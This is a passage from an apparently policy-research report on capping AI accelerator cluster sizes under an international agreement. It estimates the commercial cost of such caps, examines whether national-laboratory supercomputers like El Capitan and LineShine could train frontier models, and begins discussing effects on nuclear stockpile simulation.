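| 10.2 TB of memory | 35 chips, 310 H100-equivalents | 23 chips, 230 H100-equivalents | 71 chips, 36 H100-equivalents |

AMD (2026) and Xu supply the specifications for the AMD and Huawei chips.

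A cap on the number of chips favours the companies that make the most powerful ones. A Rubin pod would have 17 times the computing capacity and twice the memory of Huawei's. Xu expects mainland China to remain behind in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Huawei has responded by linking more chips together, which a cap on their number would prevent.

A cap on computing capacity would reverse the advantage for much of inference. Huawei's 253 chips could hold a model of 6 trillion one-byte parameters with 30 TB to spare, while neither American pod could hold it. Huawei's pod could also read its memory at about 1,000 TB a second, compared with 280 for the 14 Rubin GPUs. Since decode spends most of its time reading memory, Huawei's pod would probably produce answers faster despite its weaker chips. But it would need far more hardware, and it would have no advantage in reading prompts,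 which depends mainly on arithmetic.

Any agreement on AI chips would need both the United States and China, and each would probably argue for the unit that suits its own industry. The MIRI draft uses both computing capacity and memory, which avoids the choice. An operator could have one Rubin GPU before reaching the computing limit, or eight Ascend 950DTs, equivalent to about four H100s, before reaching the memory limit. A hard cap based on both measures would be severe for everyone.

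Memory is the best single measure of what inference needs, and it is easier to check than speed because it does not depend on precision. But a memory cap is a poor way to restrict training. Within 10.2 TB of memory, Rubin GPUs provide more than twice the computing capacity of H100s, and the gap will widen if arithmetic keeps improving faster than memory. Some chips would also count for very little toward the cap. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack, for example, connects 256 processors that use only the small, fast memory on the chips themselves.

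### Tying the cap to the largest approved model

A regulator could instead cap each pod's memory at the size of the largest approved model, plus an allowance for caches. A model with 10 trillion one-byte parameters takes 10 TB, so a 50% allowance would bring the cap to 15 TB, or 52 Rubin GPUs. The cap would rise only when the regulator approved a larger model, which would rarely happen during a halt.

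This approach matches operators' needs more closely than a fixed number of chips does, but it depends on information that developers often keep secret. Lucid Computing, for example, had to estimate the size of Claude Fable. A developer could also inflate a model to qualify for a bigger pod. In an MoE model, this would add little computation, because the extra experts could take up memory while rarely being used. If each operator's cap depended on its own model, the company with the largest model would also get the largest pods, which a common cap would avoid.

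The rule would still need a ceiling on computing capacity, since 52 Rubin GPUs have as much of it as 460 H100s. The most durable rule seems to be one that bases the memory cap on the largest approved model and sets the computing ceiling high enough that memory is usually the tighter limit. Regulators would have to review the ceiling as chips changed. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap, which could accommodate such reviews, and a fixed set, which would lock in the pod size at the factory.

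### Changing products already built

Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of large-scale sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If a cap of 128 H100-equivalents forced operators to switch off all but 14 GPUs in each rack, about $16 billion of that equipment would sit unused.

Dividing the racks into smaller groups would waste much less. Each Vera Rubin rack has 18 trays of four GPUs, so it could become six groups of 12 with every GPU still running. The operator would mainly lose the savings from sharing one copy of the weights among 72 GPUs, and the largest models would no longer fit in one group.

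How easily a system can be divided depends on its wiring, and optical links between racks are a natural place to divide it. Google builds its recent TPU pods from blocks of 64 chips joined through optical switches, and the full Atlas 950 design puts 64 chips in each of its 128 computing cabinets. Nvidia's planned group of 576 chips would split into eight ordinary racks.

Within a rack, copper makes it harder to physically divide the GPUs. Nvidia's rack keeps working when several switch trays are missing, so removing switches would slow the links without separating the GPUs. An operator could divide the rack by changing the switches' settings, but could undo the change almost as quickly. New sets of cables that connected only some of the trays would be a stronger barrier. Kyber's single circuit board would probably need a redesign, and the reported delay of more than a year suggests how long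 that could take.

For new equipment, makers could rely on smaller products they already sell. Nvidia offers Rubin GPUs in servers of eight. Each server provides about 70 H100-equivalents, so it would fit under limit B even if that limit counted computing capacity. Under limit A, the same server could use only one of its eight GPUs.

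## What would capped clusters cost commercial clouds?

Dividing the world's AI hardware into pods of 72 to 128 accelerators would probably cost around $30 billion a year, about a tenth of what serving AI models costs now. Plausible estimates range from $2 billion to $280 billion, mainly because nobody has measured how much capacity operators would waste. Much smaller pods, or a router that makes prompt caches useless, could cost far more than $30 billion.

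### Idle chips in part-filled pods

A pod's leftover chips are stranded when no waiting job can use them. A 72-chip job on a 128-chip pod leaves 56 chips idle, or 44% of the pod. A 72-chip pod fits only two 32-chip copies of a model, which leaves 8 chips idle, or 11%. Jobs that need just over half a pod are the worst fit. For example, a 65-chip job leaves 49% of a 128-chip pod idle.

Without pod boundaries, an operator could combine idle chips from different pods to run another job. If two 128-chip pods each run a 72-chip job, they have 112 idle chips in total. That is enough for a third 72-chip job, but the link between the pods is too slow to run it across both.

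Smaller jobs can fill many of these gaps. In the first example, jobs of 32, 16 and 8 chips would together use all 56 idle chips. Operators can also change the size of a job, particularly in serving. A model copy that runs on 72 chips can usually run on 64, and two copies of that size fill a 128-chip pod. Serving should therefore leave fewer chips idle than these examples suggest, unless a model needs so much memory that the operator has little choice of size.

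### Spare capacity in separate pools

Operators also need spare capacity because requests arrive unevenly. If a service needs R units of capacity on average and its requests arrive independently, its demand typically varies by about √R. Square-root staffing, a rule from queueing theory, sets total capacity at:

R + β√R

Here β is a safety factor, and with β = 2, demand exceeds capacity about 2% of the time. A single pool serving 10,000 units of load then needs 200 spare units, or 2% of its load. If the same load is split evenly across 100 separate pools, each pool serves 100 units and needs 20 spare units, or 20%. The total rises to 2,000 spare units.

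If every pod holds the same model, a load balancer can send each request to any pod with room, so 100 pods need little more spare capacity than one big pool. Companies large enough to do this own most cloud hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

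The 20% figure applies when something ties requests to particular pods, such as a customer's contract for dedicated machines or a licence that limits a pod to one use. Some companies already divide their hardware this way by choice. *ModelLess* (2026) describes inference platforms that reserve enough GPUs to meet each online service's peak demand and run batch jobs on separate hardware. A batch job may therefore wait while GPUs reserved for an online service sit idle.

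Lucid Computing's random router, part of limit C, would cause a similar loss because it ignores how busy each pod is. A rack that handles about 515 requests at once, as in one of SemiAnalysis's tests, would need about 9% spare capacity under random routing. Picking two pods at random and using the less busy one would avoid the need for most of that spare capacity, but inspectors would have to check that a cheater couldn't use this method to steer requests.

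### Stranding in Alibaba's cluster

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on stranding. It covers six months of work on 155,410 GPUs that 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba share. The data exclude the pretraining of very large models, which usually runs on its own clusters.

Most of the jobs would fit in any of the proposed pods. The median job requested 2 GPUs and the mean was 11. In an older Alibaba cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs, described in *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues), the median was 1 and the mean was 2.6. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that only 0.72% of the newer cluster's execution records were for requests of 16 or more GPUs. But a few jobs were very large, and one used more than 2,000 GPUs at once.

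An eight-GPU server works like a very small pod for jobs that must stay on one machine. Li and colleagues found that about 5,000 idle GPUs, or 17% of the idle GPUs and 3% of the whole cluster, could not be used for a new job needing eight GPUs and 64 CPU cores. Most were stranded because other jobs occupied part of the server. When the job needed 128 CPU cores, the share rose to 28% of idle GPUs, mainly because servers ran out of CPU cores. A pod's accelerators could likewise be stranded because the pod had run out of another resource.

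Li and colleagues also tested jobs that span many servers. In this cluster, each access switch connects 32 to 64 servers, or roughly 256 to 512 GPUs. In a common collective operation, data moves about 27% faster between GPUs that share a switch, so users often ask for all their GPUs to be on one switch. The table shows how many more jobs the idle GPUs could have run with and without that requirement.

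| GPU type | 128-GPU jobs, any switches | 128-GPU jobs, one switch each | 256-GPU jobs, any switches | 256-GPU jobs, one switch each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nvidia L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A (another maker's chip) | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| All types, mixing allowed | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

The losses affect only GPUs that were already idle, though they look severe for some chips. Across all GPU types, the condition ruled out 50 jobs of 128 GPUs each, which would have used 6,400 GPUs, or 4% of the cluster. The 256-GPU jobs it ruled out would have used 6%. Smaller jobs could still use many of those GPUs.

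Limit B would restrict job placement more than Alibaba's switches do. A 128-GPU job needs only a quarter to a half of the GPUs on one switch, but under limit B it would need an empty pod. Alibaba's users can also spread a job over several switches if they accept a slower connection, but spreading one over several pods would be impractical.

### Moving jobs to free whole pods

Operators can recover some stranded chips by moving running jobs together. Alibaba's scheduler routinely looks for servers it can empty by moving their jobs elsewhere. It starts each job's new copy before stopping the old one, so users see no interruption. In a replay of two months of work, this reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2%. The scheduler cannot move the 40% of tasks that users have marked as too important to disturb.

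*COMPASS-ABS* (2026) describes a 90-minute period in a simulation based on an Alibaba trace, during which six existing scheduling methods kept jobs waiting the whole time. Enough GPUs were idle in total, but the next job needed more than 30 completely empty servers, and the five methods that never moved running jobs left only 20 to 30. The new method packed jobs more tightly and moved some while they ran, which cut the total waiting time to about 10 minutes.

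Slow links would make this harder between pods, because moving a job's data could take minutes under limit C and days under limit B. For inference, an operator could avoid the transfer by keeping the same model in every pod and moving only the requests. Moving a training job requires moving its current state, so under limit B training jobs would have to stay where they started.

Better scheduling could offset some of the losses, because clusters already waste a lot of capacity. Zhang and Liao found that 52.7% of execution records in the Alibaba data never became ready to run, even though almost all had been assigned to machines with enough GPUs. In a simulation that admitted jobs in order of arrival, such jobs held 43.6% of the cluster's GPUs. Giving priority to the jobs most likely to start cut this to 27.2%. That saving is larger than the stranding measured at Alibaba. The simulation assumes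 that changing the order does not affect whether a job starts, which Zhang and Liao have not tested on a live cluster.

Low utilization is a less reliable sign of spare capacity. Zhang and Liao cite a survey that puts GPU utilization at Alibaba, Microsoft, SenseTime and other companies at 25–50%. In Li and colleagues' data, generative AI services used only 5% of their GPUs' computing cores but 94% of the GPUs' memory, which left too little memory to take on much more work.

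### Spare chips for failures

Each pod also needs its own spare chips. Suppose that each accelerator fails once every five years, as in the earlier failure estimate, and that a repair takes three days. An average of 0.2 chips in a 128-chip pod would then be out of service at any time. A job that needs a fixed number of chips could run 98% of the time with one spare and 99.9% with two. Two spares are 1.6% of the pod's chips.

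A single pool of 12,800 chips would have about 21 out of service on average, and 30 spares would usually be enough. Splitting the same chips into 100 pods with two spares each would take 200. Both spare counts would be higher if one faulty chip took its whole server offline. Stranded chips can serve as spares, though, so the 8 left over in a 72-chip pod are not entirely wasted.

Google's optical switches address the same problem on a larger scale, because they let an operator replace a broken 64-chip block with a working one elsewhere in the pod. Suppose 2% of the blocks in a 4,096-chip pod are out of service on average and each job needs 1,024 chips, or 16 blocks. If each job had to use a fixed quarter of the pod, it could run only when all 16 blocks in that quarter were working, which would be 72% of the time. If jobs could use any working blocks, the pod could almost always run three jobs,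 and could run a fourth 27% of the time, raising the usable share of the pod from 72% to 82%. A cap of 128 chips would eliminate this advantage, but it would also prohibit the large jobs that benefit most.

The fixed set, which ties each chip to its pod at the factory, would make failures more expensive. If one failure in five required a new chip and the pod could not accept replacements, it would lose about 4% of its chips every year. Over four years, its capacity would average about 8% below the original level. A secure way to add replacement chips would avoid most of this loss.

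### Machines that change jobs at night

Demand for chatbots and other online services falls at night, and operators can use the idle machines for other work. At Alibaba, high-priority jobs account for 68% of GPU capacity on average. Low-priority jobs, which cost users less and may be stopped at short notice, raise the total to 93%. Users can put a service on standby when they don't need it, which frees up to about 10,000 GPUs around midnight. Other jobs use 90% of the standby time. When the service needs its GPUs again, the job using them takes 13 seconds on average to release them.

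A rule that banned training on inference pods would barely reduce this benefit at Alibaba. Li and colleagues' figures imply that training is only about 5% of the low-priority work and that about 94% is offline inference, such as generating data or evaluating models. Any of the three limits could allow offline inference at night. Training jobs also request more GPUs by day than late at night, so they do little to balance the daily cycle of online services.

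The loss could be greater at a frontier developer, which has large training and research workloads that can use idle machines at any hour. But if an agreement prohibits those workloads, losing them is a cost of the ban rather than of the cluster limits. Permitted training would be affected mainly under limit C, which allows only inference on its pods.

Under limit C, loading a 6-trillion-parameter model would take longer than the quiet period, so operators would have to keep such models in the pod's restricted storage to use them for night work.

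### How much hardware there is, and what it costs

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three to six months, the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was running by then. Cumulative sales tripled during the year, which implies that manufacturers sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s in 2025.

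Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 sales would be about 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to 53 million. With the same installation delays, 33 to 42 million would be running at the end of the year.

These numbers are uncertain. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in each direction. The data omit smaller chipmakers and do not subtract retired chips. They also compare chips by peak 8-bit speed, which is a poor guide to memory. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew much faster than its 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

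Rental prices vary even for the same chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Scarcity has pushed these prices up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that H100 rents had risen 40% and linked the increase to demand for coding agents and open models.

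Newer chips provide the same computing power more cheaply. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs $2.65 an hour, or about $1.06 per H100-equivalent hour. OpenAI's spending suggests a figure in between. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. If its computing power quadruples over the year from 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it will pay an average of roughly $1.55 per H100-equivalent hour.

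An estimate based on revenue is higher. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. If it has about 50,000 GPUs, in line with the paper's figures for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, its revenue is about $2.20 per H100-equivalent hour, including the operator's profit.

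No one has published the share of the world's AI computing power used for serving. At Alibaba, online and offline inference make up 76% of the work. Frontier developers use a larger share of their hardware for training and research than Alibaba does. If they have 45% of the world's computing power and use half of it for serving, and everyone else matches Alibaba's 76%, the global share is 64%.

### The yearly bill

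The next table combines these figures for pods of 72 to 128 accelerators. It assumes that operators buy or rent enough extra hardware to serve as many requests as before, and that the links can carry all the traffic.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators running (H100-equivalents) | 30 million | 40 million | 50 million |
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | $1.00 | $1.50 | $2.74 |
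| Share used for serving | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Extra hardware for stranding | 0% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Extra hardware for lost pooling | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Extra hardware for failures | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Total extra hardware | 2% | 10% | 31% |
| Yearly cost | $2 billion | $32 billion | $280 billion |

In the middle column, the formula is:

40 million × 8,760 hours × $1.50 × 60% × 10% ≈ $32 billion

The middle figure for stranding is consistent with the 3–6% of Alibaba's GPUs that large jobs could not use. The figure for lost pooling assumes that 15% of serving runs in separate pools that need 20% spare capacity, and the figure for failures assumes two spare chips per pod. In the low case, operators balance requests almost perfectly and resize their model copies to fill every pod.

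The high case assumes that all serving uses 32-chip copies on 72-chip pods, that a router assigns requests at random, and that pods cannot accept replacement chips. It also assumes that the newest hardware is as expensive to use as H100s. These assumptions are unlikely to all hold at once, so $280 billion is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

The bill depends most on the amount of extra hardware. With every other input at its middle value, raising that amount from 2% to 31% raises the bill from $6 billion to $98 billion. Varying the price instead moves the bill from $21 billion to $58 billion. The stock of accelerators and the share used for serving each have a smaller effect, with a combined range of $21 billion to $39 billion. A trial that ran real inference traffic on pods for a few months would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of the world's chips.

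The middle estimate is somewhat less than Anthropic's current spending on compute and infrastructure, which Josh You puts at close to $40 billion a year (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). It is about 3% of the nearly $1 trillion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend on data centres in 2026.

### Extra costs under each limit

Limit A would add a much larger cost for large models, because serving them on groups of 16 H100-equivalents often makes each answer two to four times as expensive. In the middle case, operators spend about $315 billion a year on serving. If 40% of that pays for large models that now run on bigger groups, doubling their cost would add about $126 billion a year, and quadrupling it would add about $380 billion.

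The 40% is a guess based on the frontier developers' share of computing power. Alibaba's internal users rely much more on small models. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 4.1% of the GPU hours used by its online services that run Qwen language models. If that share held worldwide, doubling the cost would add just $13 billion. Customers would also switch to smaller models instead of paying four times as much, so part of the loss would be lower-quality answers. These figures exclude the largest models, which limit A would in effect remove from the market, and new chips too powerful to use in groups.

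Limit C's random router could cost more than stranding, lost pooling and failures combined. Without prompt caches, serving coding agents would cost about six times as much. If these agents account for a tenth of spending on serving, that would add nearly $160 billion a year. Letting each conversation return to the same pod would avoid most of this cost, but it would weaken the router's protection against covert training.

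Under limit B, the links would leave pods mostly idle unless operators heavily compressed their text. Buying ten times as many pods to make up for this is not realistic.

### The value of forbidden training

Developers would also lose the training runs that the agreement prohibits. Preventing those runs is the purpose of the agreement, so this loss should not be counted among the costs to permitted users. Its size depends on how much computing power the frontier developers have. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

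If they have 45% and use half of it for training and research, that work occupies 9 million H100-equivalents in the middle case and costs $118 billion a year. Some of the research would remain legal, but the forbidden part could be worth more than its hardware cost, because developers presumably expect new models to earn more than they cost to train.

Moving those 9 million H100-equivalents to serving would increase the 24 million already in use there by more than a third. In the middle case, pod losses would require only 2.4 million extra, so customers might pay less for AI than they do now. The lower prices could be short-lived if the agreement also restricted chip production. If demand for serving tripled every year, as the stock of computing power did in 2025, it would use up the surplus in less than three months.

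## Could national-laboratory supercomputers train frontier models?

Some national-laboratory supercomputers could train models close to the frontier. El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, could in principle do about 10^26 training operations in three months, more than Anthropic used for most of the models it released in 2026. The five largest public machines together have less than 1% of the world's AI computing power, so they add little to the risk today. They would matter much more under an agreement that divided commercial clusters into pods but left scientific machines whole.

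### Five exascale machines

An exascale computer can perform at least 10^18 64-bit operations a second, or one exaflop. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) lists the top five machines in November 2026, in order: LineShine in Shenzhen; El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora in the United States; and JUPITER in Germany.

The ranking depends on 64-bit arithmetic, while developers train language models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The table therefore uses 16-bit peak speeds and assumes that training achieves 30% of the peak. For El Capitan, 90 days of training comes to:

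44,500 chips × 0.98 × 10^15 × 30% × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^26

| Machine | Chips | Network link per chip | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Training in 90 days (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 45,360 LX2 CPUs | 800 Gbit/s | 11 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 12 months |
| El Capitan | about 44,500 AMD MI300A | 200 Gbit/s | 44 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3 months |
| Frontier | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 200 Gbit/s | 14 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 9 months |
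| Aurora | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 267 Gbit/s | 53 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 months |
| JUPITER | about 23,500 Nvidia GH200 | 200 Gbit/s | 23 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 5 months |

*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the LineShine specifications and Frontier's node count. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives peaks for JUPITER and for LUMI, which uses the same chips as Frontier. Published counts of El Capitan's chips range from about 44,500 to 46,000, a difference that barely changes the result.

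Aurora's figure is probably too high. In 2025, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory trained AERIS, an AI weather model, on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes and sustained 10.2 exaflops, about a fifth of the chips' rated speed. At that rate, Aurora would do 8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, somewhat fewer than El Capitan would.

### Is 10^26 operations enough?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes this statement to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some models took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement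 learning after the main training run.

The strongest models may have used more computation than most. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers the possibility that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. El Capitan would need about nine months for that. Nesov also estimates that better methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective, which would cut the time back to three months.

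A laboratory might not have those methods, because developers keep them secret. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If a laboratory needed three times as much computation for the same result, a model that took Anthropic 10^26 operations would take nine months on El Capitan and almost three years on LineShine. Developers also run many experiments before a final training run, and a laboratory with one big machine would have to run those on it too.

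El Capitan could pass the MIRI draft's much lower prohibition threshold of 10^24 operations in less than a day, and LineShine could pass it in three and a half days.

### Models that public machines have trained

The assumption of 30% utilisation has some support. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested language-model training on Frontier and reached 38% of peak speed with a 22-billion-parameter model, 36% with 175 billion parameters and 32% with a trillion. The trillion-parameter test used 3,072 GPU dies, about 4% of the machine. The researchers timed training steps but did not train the model to completion, so the test does not show what speed Frontier could sustain for months at full scale.

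A public supercomputer has already trained a model past the MIRI limit. In 2025, a group of Swiss institutions trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 GH200 chips on the Alps supercomputer. JUPITER uses the same kind of chip. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run took about 6 × 10^24 operations.

Smaller projects can use their chips much less efficiently. French researchers trained Lucie 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the Jean Zay supercomputer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training on about 2.3 trillion tokens took 574,564 H100-hours. At six operations per parameter per token, the training required about 10^23 operations, or 5% of what the chips could have done at peak speed in that time. Argonne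 is also developing AuroraGPT, a family of language models for science, on Aurora.

In the largest demonstration in China, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a materials model, an 11.5-billion-parameter mixture of experts that predicts the forces between atoms, as described in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. On almost all of LineShine, the training ran at 1.2 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, 24% of the machine's peak. It lost less than 10% of its efficiency as they added processors. The model needs 32-bit precision and an extra round of differentiation, both of which language models avoid. A language model might therefore run several times faster, but nobody has published a full-scale test of one on LineShine.

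### What stands in the way

Most of these machines have slower links than commercial clusters. An H100 in a commercial cluster typically has a 400 Gbit/s network link, twice as fast as the link for each chip in El Capitan or JUPITER. The difference would hardly slow the training of a dense model. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, exchanging gradients required only about 1 GB/s per chip, and El Capitan's links carry 25 GB/s.

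A mixture-of-experts model would put more traffic on the links. Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 2.2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an MI300A running at 30% of its peak could process about 1,300 tokens a second. Each token generates up to 10 MB of expert traffic in the forward pass and about as much in the backward pass. The total could reach 26 GB/s, slightly more than El Capitan's links can carry. Developers can reduce this traffic by sending each token to experts on only a few nodes, as DeepSeek did.

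Software may slow training more than the network does. Developers write most training programs for Nvidia's chips first, which helps JUPITER but not the other four machines. Dongarra reports that LineShine supports PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models. But its engineers made the attention step of language models almost 14 times faster by writing special code for the LX2, which suggests how slowly unadapted programs can run.

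The machines also have many other users. Using all of Frontier for ninety days would take about 20 million node-hours, a third of what its two main programmes used in 2024. Training Lucie, a small model, took about 5% of the annual capacity of Jean Zay's H100s. A scientific committee would probably not give one project the whole machine for three months, but a government that considered the model a national priority could overrule the committee.

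### LineShine has no accelerators

A rule that covered only GPUs and other accelerators would miss LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer. Its LX2 processor is a CPU with 304 cores, but each core contains a matrix engine, a circuit for the arithmetic that dominates AI training. One LX2 can perform 241 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and three quarters that of its A100, which developers used to train frontier models in the early 2020s.

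One LineShine cabinet holds 512 of these processors, which together have the computing capacity of about 125 H100s, almost as much as a pod under limit B. LineShine also has about eight times as much network bandwidth per operation as an H100 cluster, which makes it unusually good at tightly coupled work, including training.

Some evidence suggests that LineShine is weak at AI for its size. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that it came fourth in a lower-precision benchmark, at 7.92 exaflops, and cites experts who warned against judging its AI performance by its TOP500 rank. An LX2 uses 690 watts, about as much as an H100, but needs roughly four times as much electricity for the same training run. A state with enough H100s would therefore have no reason to train on LineShine, but one that had agreed to limit its accelerators might, and it could build more CPU machines.

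Climate scientists could avoid limits on AI chips by using CPUs, as the French ARP-GEM model does, but an exemption for all CPUs would also exempt LineShine. Dongarra reports that LineShine's users ran a 1 km model of the whole Earth system at about one simulated year per day, so a cap strict enough to prevent training would also prevent valuable climate work. Defining an AI chip by its speed would help, since LineShine's LX2 processor has about 18 times the 64-bit speed of the processor in Japan's Fugaku. But if chip designers keep adding matrix engines to ordinary server CPUs, any fixed definition would cover more and more of them.

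Enforcement would also be difficult. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports that the LX2's network interfaces are inside the processor package, so inspectors could not limit the links by replacing network cards and would have to control the cables and switches instead. It would also be hard to check how many of the chips exist, because their manufacturer is undisclosed.

### Science and AI on the same machines

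Another large Chinese machine, the Sugon 8000, does both kinds of work. 赵 describes it as a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators and the country's largest computing facility for AI in science. Its operators have adapted more than 2,300 open AI models to run on it. The SD3 weather model's record run used about a quarter of its accelerators.

The cluster also contributed to the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, the leading award for scientific supercomputing. A ten-member Chinese team won it for simulating the electrons in an iron-molybdenum compound that helps an enzyme turn nitrogen into ammonia. Swayne (2026) reports in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* that the winners tuned their program for LineShine and a second machine, which they called only "China's New-generation Intelligent Super-computer". 赵 identifies the second machine as the Sugon 8000,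 based on company announcements and other public information. On LineShine, the program reached 1.456 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 58.9% of the peak.

Zhou and colleagues trained their materials model on about 45,000 accelerators of the same Chinese machine, reaching 35.5% of their 32-bit peak. The results imply a peak of about 66 trillion 32-bit operations a second per accelerator. If the chips are twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, as the LX2 is, all 100,000 could perform about 3 × 10^25 training operations in 90 days, slightly fewer than Frontier could. The machine is absent from the TOP500's top five, so inspectors could not rely on that list to find every large public computer.

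The United States is deliberately combining the two uses. In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade by using AI, and put the Department of Energy in charge (see Zhang's 2026 interview with the mission's director, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By October 2026, the programme had 297 projects. The latest awards were for what the department calls "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

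New laboratory machines increasingly use the same hardware as commercial AI clusters. Los Alamos plans two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA 2026). In October 2025, the Department of Energy and Nvidia announced a much larger system for Argonne called Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. If those GPUs were as fast as the ones in a GB200 rack, Solstice could do nearly 6 × 10^26 training operations in 90 days, more than the five exascale machines could do combined.

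### A small share of the world's computing power

The five exascale machines equal about 150,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. By the earlier middle estimate, about 40 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide in late 2026, so the five machines have roughly 0.4% of the total. OpenAI alone started the year with 1.7 million, nearly 40 times El Capitan's total.

Individual commercial sites are also larger. A 100-megawatt data centre with 50,000 Blackwell GPUs has the computing power of about 125,000 H100s, almost as much as all five supercomputers combined. AI companies are now building sites of around a gigawatt. With the same chips, one could perform about 3 × 10^27 training operations in 90 days, 30 times as many as El Capitan.

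Commercial demand may widen the gap. Only 27 systems were new to the November 2026 TOP500, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the slow turnover to AI data centres buying up new hardware.

If an agreement divided every commercial cluster into pods under limit B or C, each pod would equal at most about 180 H100s. El Capitan would have roughly 250 times the computing capacity of the largest pod, and it has a fast network and a staff experienced in running jobs across the whole machine. An unconditional exemption for scientific supercomputers would therefore leave a government with a ready-made training cluster. The government's breakout time would depend mainly on how quickly it could clear the job queue and adapt its software.

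## How would cluster caps affect nuclear stockpile simulation?

Any of the three limits would prevent the largest simulations that the United States runs to check its nuclear weapons without exploding them. Most routine simulations would fit in a pod under limit B or C, but the largest published runs need 2 to 60 times the memory of a limit B pod. Exempting the weapons laboratories would avoid this loss but would leave large, fast clusters in buildings that foreign inspectors cannot enter.

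### Simulation in place of tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Since then it has relied on a programme called stockpile stewardship to keep its weapons safe and reliable. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the programme. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing* describes it as a combination of old test results, computer simulation and new experiments.

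Before 1992, designers adjusted their computer codes to match test results. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that such codes work for small changes to a tested design but may fail for larger ones. Weapons change even without a redesign, because materials age and factories can no longer make some of the original parts. The laboratories therefore want codes that can predict a weapon's behavior without test results to compare against.

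That aim led to a series of supercomputers. ASCI Red, which Sandia National Laboratories began using in the late 1990s, could perform about a trillion 64-bit operations a second. Trinity at Los Alamos and Sierra at Livermore followed, and then El Capitan, which cost $620 million according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

### Why the codes are tightly coupled

The codes calculate together how materials move under extreme pressure and how neutrons and X-rays pass through those materials. Older codes saved memory by assuming that a weapon was symmetrical, but real weapons have features that break the symmetry, so the most realistic simulations are three-dimensional.

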